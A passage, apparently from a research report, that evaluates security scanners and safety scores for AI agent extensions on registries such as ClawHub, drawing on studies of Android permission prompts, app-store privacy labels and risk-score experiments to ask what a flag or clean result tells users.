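| Truong-Le and colleagues | Any alert | 91% | 55% |
| *SkillGate* | Any finding | 82% | 86% |
| *SkillGate* | Medium or above | 47% | 17% |
| *Malicious SkillBench* | Medium or above | 13% | 2.5% |
| *SkillGate* | High or above | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| *Malicious SkillBench* | High or above | 6.4% | 0.8% |

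Detection rates also depend on the test set. With medium findings included, the scanner caught 47 percent of malicious skills in *SkillGate* and 13 percent in *Malicious SkillBench*. One likely reason is that *Malicious SkillBench* gave the scanners only each skill's SKILL.md file, so they couldn't check its scripts. The choice of benign skills affects the number of false alarms, since ordinary developer tools contain many more commands that resemble attacks than writing aids would.

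SkillSpector's results vary just as widely. It flagged almost half of all skills on ClawHub. In *Malicious SkillBench*, where it ran without its language model and only "DO NOT INSTALL" counted as a flag, it flagged 3.3 percent of the malicious skills and 0.2 percent of the benign ones.

Adding a language model to a scanner doesn't necessarily improve it. When Truong-Le and colleagues turned on the optional language model in Cisco's scanner, it caught fewer malicious skills (68 instead of 73) and flagged more benign ones (40 instead of 33). They used a small model, so a stronger one might do better. Users learn very little from a registry's report of "no issues found by Cisco" unless the registry also states which findings it counts, which files the scanner read and whether the scanner used a language model.

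### What a flag or a clean result tells the user

Even when a scanner's sensitivity and specificity are known, they don't tell a user how likely it is that a flagged extension has a problem. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all extensions that have the problem before any scan. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, then the chance that a flag is right is

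s × b / (s × b + (1 − t) × (1 − b))

Suppose that 5 percent of extensions need review and that the language-model scanner performs as it did for Xiong and Zhang, with a sensitivity of 61.06 percent and a specificity of 81.28 percent. Out of 10,000 extensions, 500 need review. The scanner flags 305 of these and misses 195. It also flags 1,778 of the 9,500 that don't need review and passes the other 7,722. About 15 percent of the 2,083 flagged extensions need review. Among the 7,917 that pass, 195 need review, so a clean result lowers the chance that an extension needs review only from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

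The same calculation for the other two scanners gives even less reassuring results:

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance that a flag is right | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 20% | 4.1% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 8% | 4.5% |

The 5 percent base rate is an assumption. If 1 percent of skills needed review, about 3 percent of the language-model scanner's flags would be correct, and if 20 percent did, about 45 percent would be. In Xiong and Zhang's pool, the published rates imply that about 39 percent of skills needed review, and 67 percent of this scanner's flags were correct. A registry that applied that 67 percent figure to a catalogue with far fewer problem skills would greatly overstate how often its flags are correct.

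The scanner's sensitivity and specificity are also uncertain. They were measured on 276 skills, all unchanged since March, and new or frequently updated skills might give different results. The 95 percent intervals run from about 53 to 70 percent for sensitivity and from 76 to 87 percent for specificity. If 5 percent of extensions need review, the chance that a flagged extension is one of them could therefore be anywhere from about 10 to 22 percent. The chance that its publisher is malicious would be lower.

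In the earlier example, the student would accept a leak risk of up to 5 percent and the lawyer up to 0.05 percent. If one in ten extensions that need review would actually leak the mailbox, and the others never would, the risk of a leak is about 1.5 percent after a flag and 0.25 percent after a clean result. The student should install the extension in both cases and the lawyer in neither, even though the risk is six times higher after a flag.

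### When disagreement isn't error

Koc and colleagues argue that disagreement between scanners should not be treated as a defect. If VirusTotal recognises malware and SkillSpector identifies skills with too much power, a registry should expect low agreement and has a good reason to run both. ClawHub's verdicts fit this explanation, since VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills and SkillSpector most of the suspicious ones.

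But Xiong and Zhang argue that low overlap alone doesn't show that scanners complement each other, because two scanners that made many random mistakes would also overlap little. Their audit allows a rough test. If each scanner finds real problems that the others miss, all three together should catch many more than the best one alone.

Based on the published rates, about 107 of the 276 skills needed review, and no scanner flagged about 37 of those. The three scanners together caught about 65 percent of the skills that needed review, compared with 61 percent for the language-model scanner alone, but specificity fell from 81 percent to about 69 percent. For the broad question of whether a skill needs review, the two extra scanners mostly added false alarms. The test is less fair to VirusTotal, because a pool this small probably contained little of the malware that it is best at finding.

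Koc and colleagues are probably right that the scanners measure different things, but this makes a combined score harder to justify. The ClawHub counts imply that flagging a skill only when at least two scanners agree would have caught at most 34 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, because usually only one scanner, or none, had raised a flag. Averaging the scanners with equal weight would give known malware that only VirusTotal detected the same score as a legitimate note-syncing skill that only SkillSpector flagged.

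Giving VirusTotal more weight would help with that case, but the weights would still depend on somebody's judgement, however good the scanners were. A number is easier to defend when it measures one thing and is labelled accordingly. Granola's 100 would have been much less confusing as an "access" score next to a separate malware result.

Xiong and Zhang similarly want registries to show what each scanner examined, which version ran and whether its result was unclear or missing. In June 2026, 3,185 skills on ClawHub lacked a usable result from at least one of the three scanners. A combined score could hide these gaps, since a score calculated from two results looks the same as one from three.

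## What people notice and understand in mobile permission requests

A safety score can only help people who notice and understand it. Much of the evidence on this comes from smartphones, whose users have long had to decide what third-party software may do. Phone makers first showed users a list of permissions before installation, then asked for each permission when an app first needed it, and later added privacy labels to the app stores.

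### The list before installation

In 2011, an Android user who pressed "Download" saw a second page listing the permissions the app requested. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Each requested permission appeared under a large category heading such as "Phone calls", with a smaller label such as "Read phone state and identity", and a tap opened a longer explanation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation.

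*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this page worked as a warning. The study used a model from research on warnings in which people must notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about the risk, in that order, before it can guide what they do. The researchers measured attention, comprehension and behaviour. They left out belief and motivation because most people had already failed at the first two steps.

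An online survey in September 2011 covered 308 Android users, and a laboratory study the following month covered 25 people. The laboratory study was a check on the survey, because people tend to exaggerate their concern about security in surveys.

In the survey, 17.5 percent of people said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. In the laboratory study, participants used their own phones to find and install a shopping coupon app while describing what they were doing. The researchers didn't mention security. After each participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people whose answers were counted, 4 (17 percent) had looked at the permissions, 10 had not looked but knew the page listed them, and 10 did not know what was on the page. Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had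 stopped. Habituation, or paying less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly, may explain this, since about 90 percent of apps triggered the warnings.

The survey measured comprehension by asking each person three questions, drawn at random from eleven, about what a permission allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right, which is the 3 percent that later papers often cite. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard, 21 percent of answers were correct, while 53 percent contained at least one correct option. The researchers learned afterwards that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which changed the right answer to the camera question.

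People did only somewhat better with an app they knew. On average, laboratory participants correctly explained 39 percent of the permissions of an app they had recently used. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Several thought that network access or a permission about phone calls would let it send texts. To tell that an app could not do something, they would have had to know that Android had a separate permission for it.

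The category headings made permissions harder to understand. Permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it allowed calls.

In the survey, 57 percent of people said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, researchers asked for details, and only 5 of 25 participants could give them. Two of those five had done very badly at explaining permissions, so people can act on a warning they don't understand. The chain therefore describes informed decisions better than it describes behaviour in general. Survey respondents who said they looked at permissions answered 30 percent of the questions correctly. If 17.5 percent of people look at a permission and 30 percent of those fully understand it, only about 5 percent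 do both.

A minority of the laboratory participants used the system as intended. Five of the 25 knew about the permissions page and correctly explained at least 70 percent of their app's permissions, and two of those five had cancelled an installation because of what they read. Felt and colleagues suggest that such users could protect others by writing reviews. This is plausible because 22 participants consulted reviews before installing the coupon app, and six had at some point learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. But the sample was small, so the result is compatible with a true share of such users anywhere from about 7 to 41 percent.

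### Expectation and purpose

The permissions page listed what an app could access but not why. In *Expectation and Purpose*, Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012) studied how much the reason matters. They asked 179 Android users about the 100 most popular apps and four kinds of data: GPS location, approximate network location, contacts, and the phone's unique ID. About 20 people considered each pairing of an app and a kind of data, saying whether they expected the app to use that data and rating their comfort from −2 to +2.

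People were more comfortable with an app's use of their data when they expected it, with a correlation of 0.91. Only 5 percent expected an app called Brightest Flashlight to use their approximate location, and their average comfort was −1.25. One participant wrote that they loved the app but might now delete it.

People were also poor at guessing why an app wanted their data. When an app used the phone's ID only for advertising or market research, 22 percent guessed the purpose and 58 percent had no idea. They did better when the app needed the data for its main function. For approximate location, 77 percent guessed correctly. The researchers had paid these participants to read carefully, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

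A separate group learned the real purpose before rating the same apps, and was more comfortable on average with all four kinds of data. A dictionary app that used location to show words others nearby were looking up averaged +0.80 in this group, compared with −0.83 in the first. The researchers could give the real purposes because they had traced where the apps sent the data. A dishonest publisher could give a false purpose that was just as reassuring. The ratings also measure how people feel about an app, which can differ from how safe it is.

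### Asking at first use

A permission list also doesn't show when an app will use its access. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), 36 people used modified phones running Android 4.1 for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, and 75 percent came when the person had no sign that the app was running. Participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing during some of the requests, and said they would have blocked 35 percent of those. The share was 29 percent when the app was visible and 43 percent when it was not. Their most common objection was that the app didn't need the access to function.

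Asking for permission every time was impossible because apps requested the most sensitive kinds of access about 213 times an hour. Android 6.0, released in 2015, adopted the compromise iPhones already used, which is to ask when an app first tries to use a sensitive permission and apply the answer to later requests. Unlike the page that Felt and colleagues studied, this system lets people refuse one permission and still keep the app.

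In practice, people refuse fairly few requests under this system. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks on their own phones and questioned them just after they made decisions. Participants refused 16 percent of requests, and they seem to have been reluctant about 10 percent or so of the permissions they granted. At the end of the study, the researchers described access that apps on each person's phone already had, without revealing that it was real. Participants were not at all comfortable with 29 percent of these cases.

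*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) found almost the same refusal rate, 16.7 percent, in 36,152 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. The average refusal rate ranged from 12 percent in the United States to 33 percent in Hong Kong. People refused 26.9 percent of unexpected requests and 12.2 percent of expected ones. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings, which, unlike these decisions, had no consequences.

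People also refused fewer requests when the app explained them, 7.1 percent compared with 15.4 percent without an explanation. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for differences between apps, people and permissions. But fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better decisions, since Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 apps in which many of the explanations gave the wrong purpose.

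Android 10 added an option to allow location only while using an app, and people chose it for two thirds of the location grants on Android 10 phones in this study. For 24 percent of all grants, people said they would have preferred to give permission temporarily. Android 11 then added a one-time option for location, the microphone and the camera. Most of the decisions in the study came from phones that had neither option.

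### One answer for many requests

Asking for permission at first use assumes that people would give the same answer later. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 131 people in early 2016. About once a day, participants saw a description of a request that an app had just made on their phone and said whether they would have allowed it. They wanted to refuse 60 percent of 4,224 requests.

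The 60 percent is far above the 16 or 17 percent in the studies of real decisions, but the gap can be explained by how the experiment worked. Refusing a request had no effect, so participants gave up nothing by doing it. The questions also covered requests that apps made in the background, while a real prompt often appears when someone is trying to use a feature and wants to continue. The 60 percent is therefore better evidence of what people would like than of what they would do.

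The researchers then took each person's first answer for an app and permission, applied it to later requests, and counted how often it matched their actual answer. They found that 53 percent of people allowed or refused nearly everything, while the other 47 percent varied their answers, depending partly on whether the app was visible.

| Rule | Match for people who varied | Match for people who rarely varied | Match for everyone | Prompts per person |
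|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| Reuse the first answer for the same app and permission | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% | 12.3 |
| Also ask separately for visible and hidden use | 64.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% | 15.8 |

The match rates here are medians. Reusing a person's first answer is a great improvement on allowing everything, but the overall match of 84.6 percent mostly reflects people who would have given the same answer every time. Among people whose answers varied with the circumstances, about a third of the reused answers were wrong. For example, someone might let a shopping app use their location to find a nearby branch but object when the app later uses it for advertising. Asking separately about hidden use added prompts without improving the match. A statistical model that learned from people's earlier answers did better, but it matched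 only 75 percent of this group's decisions.

Wijesekera and colleagues consider even these results optimistic for Android 6.0. An earlier study found that 79 percent of first requests revealed nothing sensitive, because an app may only be checking, for example, whether the phone can provide a location. Android would still ask for permission then, and the user's answer would also cover the later request that reads the location.

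### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google followed in 2022 with its Data Safety section. These labels are the developer's own summary of what happens to the data, unlike permissions, which control what an app can access and which the phone enforces. Apple's label groups data by whether the developer uses it to track users, links it to them, or collects it without linking it to them. Google's separates data the app collects from data it shares, and also shows whether the app encrypts data in transit and whether users can have it deleted. Both stores show a short version on the app's page and list purposes and exact types of data in a longer one.

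The entries in Android apps' Data Safety labels are often unreliable. In *Disclosure Divergence*, Khatun and Bello (2026) used a language model to compare the labels of 6,051 apps with their developers' privacy policies. The two disagreed on 33 percent of entries for data collection and 31 percent for data sharing, mostly because the label left out something the policy mentioned. More than 90 percent of apps had at least one mismatch.

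The one-third figure is more informative than the 90 percent. Each app has 28 entries, covering 14 categories of data for both collection and sharing. If the language model misread 5 percent of them at random, about three quarters of perfectly consistent apps would show at least one mismatch. A mismatch also doesn't show which document is wrong, since a cautious lawyer may write a policy that covers more than the app does.

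Other comparisons found similar discrepancies. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) examined 70 apps by hand and found that 37 percent of the labels listed no data sharing although the privacy policy indicated some. Another 11 percent overreported, for instance by listing every type of data. According to *PrivPRISM* (2026), an earlier study of more than 100,000 apps available in both stores found that 60 percent reported different practices to Apple and Google. Some of these differences may come from the stores' different definitions, but users cannot easily tell.

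People don't necessarily know that privacy labels come from developers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* (2022). Few knew that the labels existed, and the interviewees assumed that Apple had written or checked them. They also found the terms unfamiliar and the labels disconnected from the settings that control permissions, so someone who disliked what they read had no obvious next step. In the interviews for *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), some people found Android's labels helpful and others found them too vague.

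In *User Understandings of Technical Terms in App Privacy Labels*, Keswani, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured which terms people misunderstand. They first surveyed 46 people about all 116 terms in the Android and iPhone labels, asking for definitions of most of them. They called a term widely understood if at least two thirds of people gave a correct or partly correct definition. 40 of 47 Android terms met this threshold, but only 21 of 41 iPhone terms did. They then gave 383 people multiple-choice questions about 27 terms that had fallen short.

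Only 4.7 percent of respondents correctly identified what Apple means by "Sensitive Info", a category that includes ethnicity, sexual orientation and political opinion. About three quarters thought it covered names, phone numbers and postal addresses. The share who answered correctly was 9.6 percent for "Device ID", an identifier unique to one device, and 41 percent for "Data Used to Track You", which Apple limits to data used for targeted advertising or sold to data brokers. These were the hardest terms, and the wrong options came from mistakes people had made in the first survey, so the figures don't measure how well people understand a typical label.

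People can understand the plain words of a label and still be wrong about its exceptions. Android users could generally define "Data Shared", but 21 of 22 wrongly thought it had to include data given to governments in response to legal requests.

### What a shorter message can fix

A safety score is best suited to solving the problems of length and jargon, and Lin and colleagues showed that simpler wording can help. They designed a permissions screen that left out minor permissions, used everyday language, explained the purpose of each access and gave the percentage of users who had been surprised by it. About 20 people tried each version for each of five apps. Participants correctly identified 58 to 75 percent of what the apps used with the standard Android screen, depending on the app, and 86 to 95 percent with the new screen, which took no longer to read.

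The test used paid readers, so it provides little evidence about whether people would notice the new screen during a normal installation. It also doesn't separate the effect of the percentages from that of the clearer wording. A registry could still use this approach. A message such as "Most users were surprised that this skill sends email addresses to another company" is easier to understand than a list of network permissions and, unlike a score of 78, includes the purpose.

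Shortening a message can make it harder to understand. Apple's label uses "Sensitive Info" where Android's has separate entries for race and ethnicity, sexual orientation, and political or religious beliefs. Android's three entries take up more space, but people understood all of them. The old "Phone calls" heading also confused people because it covered too much. A safety score covers far more than either heading, so it is even easier to misread, as with granola's risk score of 100. Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe specific risks, such as using up a data plan, instead of technical resources, such as "full Internet access". A score avoids technical terms but doesn't name the risk.

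Experiments have added risk scores to app listings to test whether a number changes people's choices. But if every listing carries a score, people may stop noticing it, as some did with Android's permissions page. Felt and colleagues advised hiding warnings about permissions with no clear risk so that the rest would stand out. For a registry, this would mean interrupting people only when a scan finds something unusual.

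In the study by Cao and colleagues, people also predicted which permissions an app would need just after installing it. They were right in only 7 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the permission, and most errors were predictions of a request that never came. The researchers also compared what people expected at installation with what they expected when a request appeared. Where they had both answers, about a quarter of requests were unexpected at installation but expected when they appeared, because people had learned more about the app by using it. People see a score on a registry page before they have learned about an extension in this way.

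Some people's answers depend on the circumstances, and a score shown at installation cannot account for that either, because the email skill keeps the same score whatever it does later. A clearer score might help these people decide whether to install the skill, but for later decisions they need to know what the agent is doing at the time. Many agents therefore also ask for permission before they act.

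## How a summary risk score changes the apps people choose

Few people read Android's permission lists, so researchers at Purdue University added a summary of each app's risk to the store listing, where people compare apps, and recorded which apps people picked. These experiments and later ones like them are the most direct evidence of the effects of safety scores. People usually choose better-scoring apps more often, but the effect shrinks when those apps have fewer stars or less familiar names.

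### One app out of two

Some of the researchers who developed the rarity score for Android permissions also tested how people would use such a score. *Effective Risk Communication for Android Apps* (Gates, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments. In one, people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, chose between two apps in a simulated app store. Some saw the standard listing, and others saw a listing with a summary of the app's risk.

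In *Experts identify easy way to improve smartphone security*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded the work, reports that participants chose the app marked as less risky 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. The share among people who saw no score would be a better comparison, but NSF doesn't give it.

Gates and colleagues also found that a score can make people more curious about security. That curiosity would be valuable if it led people to find out which risks matter to them, but it may not lead them to read much. In *Too Much Too Late*, Rajivan and Camp had 480 people install apps from a simulated store, where they could open each permission to see an explanation. Across eight categories of apps, 78 percent never opened an explanation, and people who saw risk icons paid no more attention to permissions than people who didn't.

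### Should more circles mean more risk or more safety?

In two laboratory experiments, Gates and colleagues showed people an app's level of risk or safety as a row of circles and measured how quickly they decided whether to install it. More filled circles meant more risk for half of the participants and more safety for the other half. People took roughly half a second to decide when they saw the level alone, and 0.75 to 0.9 seconds when they also saw a user rating. They decided faster with the safety version in both experiments. We can infer from such quick responses how easily people read the symbol, but not how well they would weigh a real decision.

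*Effective risk communication for end users* (Chen, Gates and colleagues, 2015) reports that safety scores also had an advantage over risk scores when people chose among apps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people expecting a higher score to be better, as it is in the user ratings shown beside it. Someone who sees four stars and four risk circles has to treat the stars as good and the circles as bad.

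The explanation is sensible, but the advantage is small and doesn't always appear. When Gates and colleagues compared the two versions by having people choose between two apps, the safety version did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Choe, Jung and colleagues (2013) designed positive and negative pictures with the same meaning for *Nudging People Away from Privacy-Invasive Mobile Apps through Visual Framing*. The privacy rating strongly affected how people perceived an app, including how trustworthy it seemed. Whether the picture was positive or negative mattered only for an app with a low rating.

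Parker (2020) found in *The Effects of Security Framing, Time Pressure, and Brand Familiarity* that safety scores guided choices better than risk scores, but not when people had to hurry. Sharma and Zhan tested security messages about the consequences of a choice and found that positive or negative wording made no difference to behaviour.

A registry has little reason to show a risk score beside star ratings, since it can easily reverse the scale so that higher is better for both. NVIDIA uses a risk score, which is harder to read than a safety score in a list of well-reviewed skills.

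### What people give up for a better score

Choosing the safer of two similar apps is easy if people don't have to give up anything else. In Rajivan and Camp's study, participants had to trade privacy against star ratings. Each category in the study's app store had eight real apps. Rajivan and Camp randomly assigned each app a star rating of 2 or 4, a privacy or risk score of 2 or 4, and one of two download counts, so that every combination appeared once. Participants had to install four apps per category, but only two had both a high star rating and good privacy, so people who wanted both had to give up one of them by their third choice.

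One group saw no privacy information beyond the usual permissions. The others saw eyes or frowning faces, where more meant more risk, or padlocks, where more meant more privacy. Half of each group first answered eight questions about online privacy, meant to bring the subject to mind. The researchers excluded people who had rushed or simply picked the top apps, which left 438 participants for analysis.

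Because there were only two possible values, an average of 3 means that half the chosen apps had the higher value, and 3.5 means that three quarters did. People who didn't see icons picked apps with high star ratings at least three quarters of the time and apps with good privacy about half the time. When people saw icons, about three quarters of their first two choices had good privacy, and the star ratings of their first two choices were about as high as without icons.

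On the third and fourth choices, both averages fell to about 3 in most of the groups with icons. Rajivan and Camp call these choices inconclusive, but we would also expect such averages if people put privacy first about as often as they put stars first. The only people who kept choosing mostly for privacy were those who saw padlocks and had answered the privacy questions first. The padlocks' success doesn't settle the argument about safety scores, because they differed from the other icons in both picture and direction.

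Gopavaram, Bhide and Camp (2020) ran a similar experiment with dating and puzzle apps in *Can You Hear Me Now?* They recruited 320 people and kept 235 after excluding those who gave contradictory answers or finished in under three minutes. Some participants saw padlocks, some heard cheers when they opened an app with a high privacy rating and jeers for a low one, and some got both padlocks and sounds.

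The researchers reported the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Padlocks alone raised the privacy ratings of the chosen apps by 0.08 for dating apps and 0.16 for puzzle apps, but neither effect was statistically significant. When the researchers put the fast participants back in, both effects were about 0.15 and significant.

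Padlocks and sounds together had effects of 0.19 for dating apps, just short of significance, and 0.31 for puzzle apps. They multiplied the odds of choosing an app with the higher privacy rating by 1.42 and 1.76, which would raise a 50 percent share to 59 and 64 percent. The star ratings of the chosen apps fell by 0.35 and 0.39, so people gave up somewhat more in stars than they gained in privacy. Gopavaram and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker for dating apps because people can see why those apps need their location.

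It is even harder to steer people away from familiar apps. In *A Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choice*, Momenzadeh and Camp (2019) recruited 60 people at places such as a public library and a farmers' market and gave them tablets with a modified version of Google's app store. The store showed up to five padlocks for each app, based on privacy grades that partly reflected whether people expected the app's use of data. Participants chose four apps in each of four categories, and the researchers compared their choices with the apps' popularity in the real store.

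The clearest change was among photo apps. PicsArt, the second most popular in the real store, had three padlocks, and only three participants chose it. The other eleven photo apps all had five padlocks, so people could avoid PicsArt without giving up much. The average number of padlocks rose from 4.69 in the real store to 4.97 in the experiment.

Among weather apps, the Weather Channel stayed in first place with four padlocks, although several alternatives had five. Some less popular apps with five padlocks moved up, but the average barely changed, from 4.26 to 4.25. Momenzadeh and Camp say participants systematically rejected Go Weather, another popular app, because of its risk. It also had four padlocks, so the score alone can't explain why people rejected it and kept the Weather Channel. Without a randomly assigned group using the ordinary store, the effect of the padlocks is hard to separate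 from differences between these 60 people and Android users in general.

Parker likewise found that people rely heavily on familiar brands when choosing apps. There is less evidence about price. Gopavaram and colleagues didn't compare free and paid apps. Momenzadeh and Camp cite earlier research in which the largest group of smartphone users said they would accept some risk to get a free app, the features they wanted, or both. They also cite a study in which clear privacy information made online shoppers willing to pay more at a site with better privacy, even when buying batteries.

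### Separate scores for privacy, money and stability

People care about different risks, which a single score can't reflect. The Purdue group therefore proposed three levels of detail: a summary score, a few scores for major kinds of risk, and the full list of permissions. To choose the scores for the middle level, Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues (2015) interviewed 19 security experts and had them sort permissions into groups (*Dimensions of risk in mobile applications*). In the interviews, the experts identified three main risks: loss of privacy, loss of money, and a device that becomes unstable or unavailable. A fourth, damage to data, emerged when they sorted the permissions. In a survey, 350 Android users reported broadly similar concerns.

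Moore, Ge and colleagues, in *Display of Major Risk Categories for Android Apps*, tested the first three categories with 408 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants made 40 choices between two apps, each with a risk score from 1 to 5 in every category. The two apps had the same score in one category, and each was better than the other in one of the remaining two, so people couldn't reduce one risk without accepting more of another.

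The risk of losing money affected people's choices most. They chose 62 percent of the apps with the lowest risk of losing money and 32 percent of those with the highest. For privacy, the share fell from 56 to 37 percent, but for stability it rose from 44 to 52 percent. In this design, an app that was better on stability had to be worse on privacy or money, and most people cared more about those, so the rise probably doesn't mean that people prefer unstable phones.

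Participants' stated concerns fit this explanation. When asked which risk was most important, 46.5 percent named money, 34.5 percent privacy and 7.3 percent stability, while 11.7 percent considered all three equal. These concerns also affected how people used the scores, which is an advantage over a single number.

Showing more scores also gives designers more ways to influence people. In another experiment by Moore and colleagues, people rated apps as riskier overall when they saw the risks as graphics instead of in a table. It isn't clear which display gave the more accurate impression.

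The full permission list remained difficult to use. In *Cybersecurity for Android Applications*, Moore had 756 people act out downloading an app with the permission screens of Android 5.0 or 6.0. Asked afterward about the permissions, people were better at identifying which ones they had seen with the older version and at explaining what they did with the newer one. Neither version was better overall, so people who look beyond a summary score may still struggle to understand the permissions behind it.

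### A checklist without a score

A store can also summarise an app's use of data without rating it. Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013), in *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process*, designed a checklist called "Privacy Facts". It showed which of eight types of information an app collected and whether the app used advertising or analytics. The checklist appeared on the app's page, before the reviews, so people saw it earlier than the usual permission list.

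The researchers first tested the checklist with 20 people in a laboratory, then with 366 people online. Participants chose between two apps in each of six categories, one of which requested fewer permissions than the other. The researchers also tested a version of the store that showed Android's ordinary permission list on the app's page, to separate the effect of the checklist's design from that of its position. The percentages below are the shares of online participants who chose the app with fewer permissions.

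| Pair of apps | Checklist on the app's page | Permissions on the app's page | Permissions after "Download" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word games | 61% | 50% | 41% |
| Calorie tracking | 73% | 73% | 56% |
| Twitter apps | 53% | 35% | 25% |
| Document scanning | 60% | 63% | 73% |
| Streaming music, with one well-known brand | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| Flight tracking, with different star ratings | 35% | 37% | 41% |

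The apps in the first four pairs had similar ratings, reviews and download counts. Across those pairs, the share averaged 49 percent with the usual permission page, 55 percent with the list on the app's page and 62 percent with the checklist. About half of the improvement came from showing the information earlier. The effect varied a lot and was reversed for document scanning. Brand and star ratings outweighed the checklist or removed its effect.

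The improvement of 13 percentage points without a score suggests that presenting plain information early accounts for part of a score's effect. One participant said the checklist mattered only when nothing else seemed to distinguish the two apps. Others wanted to know why an app needed their data, which neither a checklist nor a score explains.

### What happens when the score is wrong

In most of the experiments with scores, researchers judged a choice by whether it agreed with the score. Gates and colleagues counted how often people chose the app marked as less risky, so the score was treated as correct by definition. Moore and colleagues arranged their scores to create trade-offs and had no separate measure of how dangerous the apps were. A participant who went against a score for good reason could only have made the results look worse.

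Rajivan and Camp assigned scores at random to real apps, as did Gopavaram and colleagues. The dating app OkCupid, for example, had different privacy ratings for different participants. Many of these ratings must have been wrong, yet they still influenced people's choices. Gopavaram and colleagues also gave each app a permission list that matched its random rating, so participants had little chance of noticing an error even if they checked the list.

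Momenzadeh and Camp used grades from outside the experiment, but didn't check whether the grades were accurate. They gave one padlock to apps that were too new to have a grade, and two to apps with the worst grade. A person would reasonably think an app with one padlock was dangerous, when it only meant that nobody had assessed the app. Few people chose these apps, but the padlock may not be the reason, because many of the apps were also unpopular in the real store. A registry that gave a low score to skills with missing scan results would make the same mistake.

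The choices were also hypothetical. Participants used simulated stores, and the working store on the tablets displayed a message that the installation had succeeded without downloading anything. Participants didn't have to use the apps they chose, so they may have been more willing to choose safety over quality than they would be in a real store.

These experiments therefore show that people follow scores, but not that they judge risk better or can tell when a score is wrong. To test for these abilities, researchers would have to use apps whose dangers they had established independently and give some of them wrong scores.

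### How accurate a score has to be

A supporter of scores could reply that people don't need better judgement if the score is usually right, because following it will lead them to safer apps anyway. This is true under some conditions. Suppose two apps do the same job and one is safer. Let *a* be the probability that the score favours the safer app, and *f* the probability that a person chooses the app the score favours. If people follow wrong scores as often as right ones, the chance that they choose the safer app is

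f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

With *f* at 77 percent, as in the first experiment, people choose the safer app 72 percent of the time if the score is right in 90 percent of pairs, and 61 percent of the time if it is right in 70 percent. A score that is right more than half the time helps people who would otherwise guess. People were more or less guessing between the evenly matched apps that Kelley and colleagues tested, since 49 percent of choices with the usual permission page went to the app with fewer permissions.

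The score has to be more accurate for people who already choose fairly well. If they would pick the safer app 60 percent of the time without help, the score has to be right in about 69 percent of pairs. If they would do so 70 percent of the time, it has to be right in 87 percent.

Counting correct comparisons also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose a person chooses between two apps 100 times. In 99 pairs, the riskier app would cost $1 more on average, and in the last pair it is malicious and would cost $500 more. A score that is right in 80 of the ordinary pairs but rates the malicious app as safer is 80 percent accurate. Compared with guessing, someone who always follows it would save about $30 on the ordinary pairs but lose $250 more on the last one. Attackers can test their extensions against public scanners before publishing them, so the most harmful extensions may be the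 ones that scanners most often get wrong.

Deciding whether to install an extension at all requires much greater accuracy, because refusing it means losing its benefits. The student with the email skill could accept a 5 percent risk of a leak. If one in ten extensions that need review would leak the mailbox, at least half of the extensions a scanner flags would have to need review before the student should heed its warnings. In the earlier example, only about 15 percent did. With the same sensitivity and base rate, the scanner's specificity would have to rise from 81 to about 97 percent.

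The lawyer has the opposite problem. The skill would be worth installing only if a clean result reduced the risk of a leak to below 0.05 percent. At the same specificity, that would require a sensitivity of about 92 percent instead of 61 percent.

### From apps to agent extensions

The findings about where and how to show a score are the most likely to apply to agent extensions. People can use a score more easily if it appears while they are comparing extensions, as it does on Tessl, and if higher numbers are better, as they are in the ratings beside it. Familiarity will probably also matter, so a popular skill or one from a well-known company may keep its users despite a mediocre score.

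Other findings depend on people having several similar products to choose from. Someone who wants a skill that summarizes email may find a dozen and can easily choose one with a better score. Someone who wants an agent to manage a RADAAR account may find only one plugin. Most of the experiments required people to choose an app, so they don't show how many would have rejected them all. This matters for the lawyer, who perhaps should install none of the dozen email skills and could be misled by seeing that one has the best score.

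A score can help people choose among several extensions only if it differs between them. In the tablet experiment, 12 of the 13 flashlight apps had five padlocks, and participants' choices did not differ statistically from those in the real store. Scores on agentskill.sh are similarly close together. A registry could stretch the scale to show larger differences, but people might then give up a more useful skill for a safety advantage that the scanner can't measure reliably.

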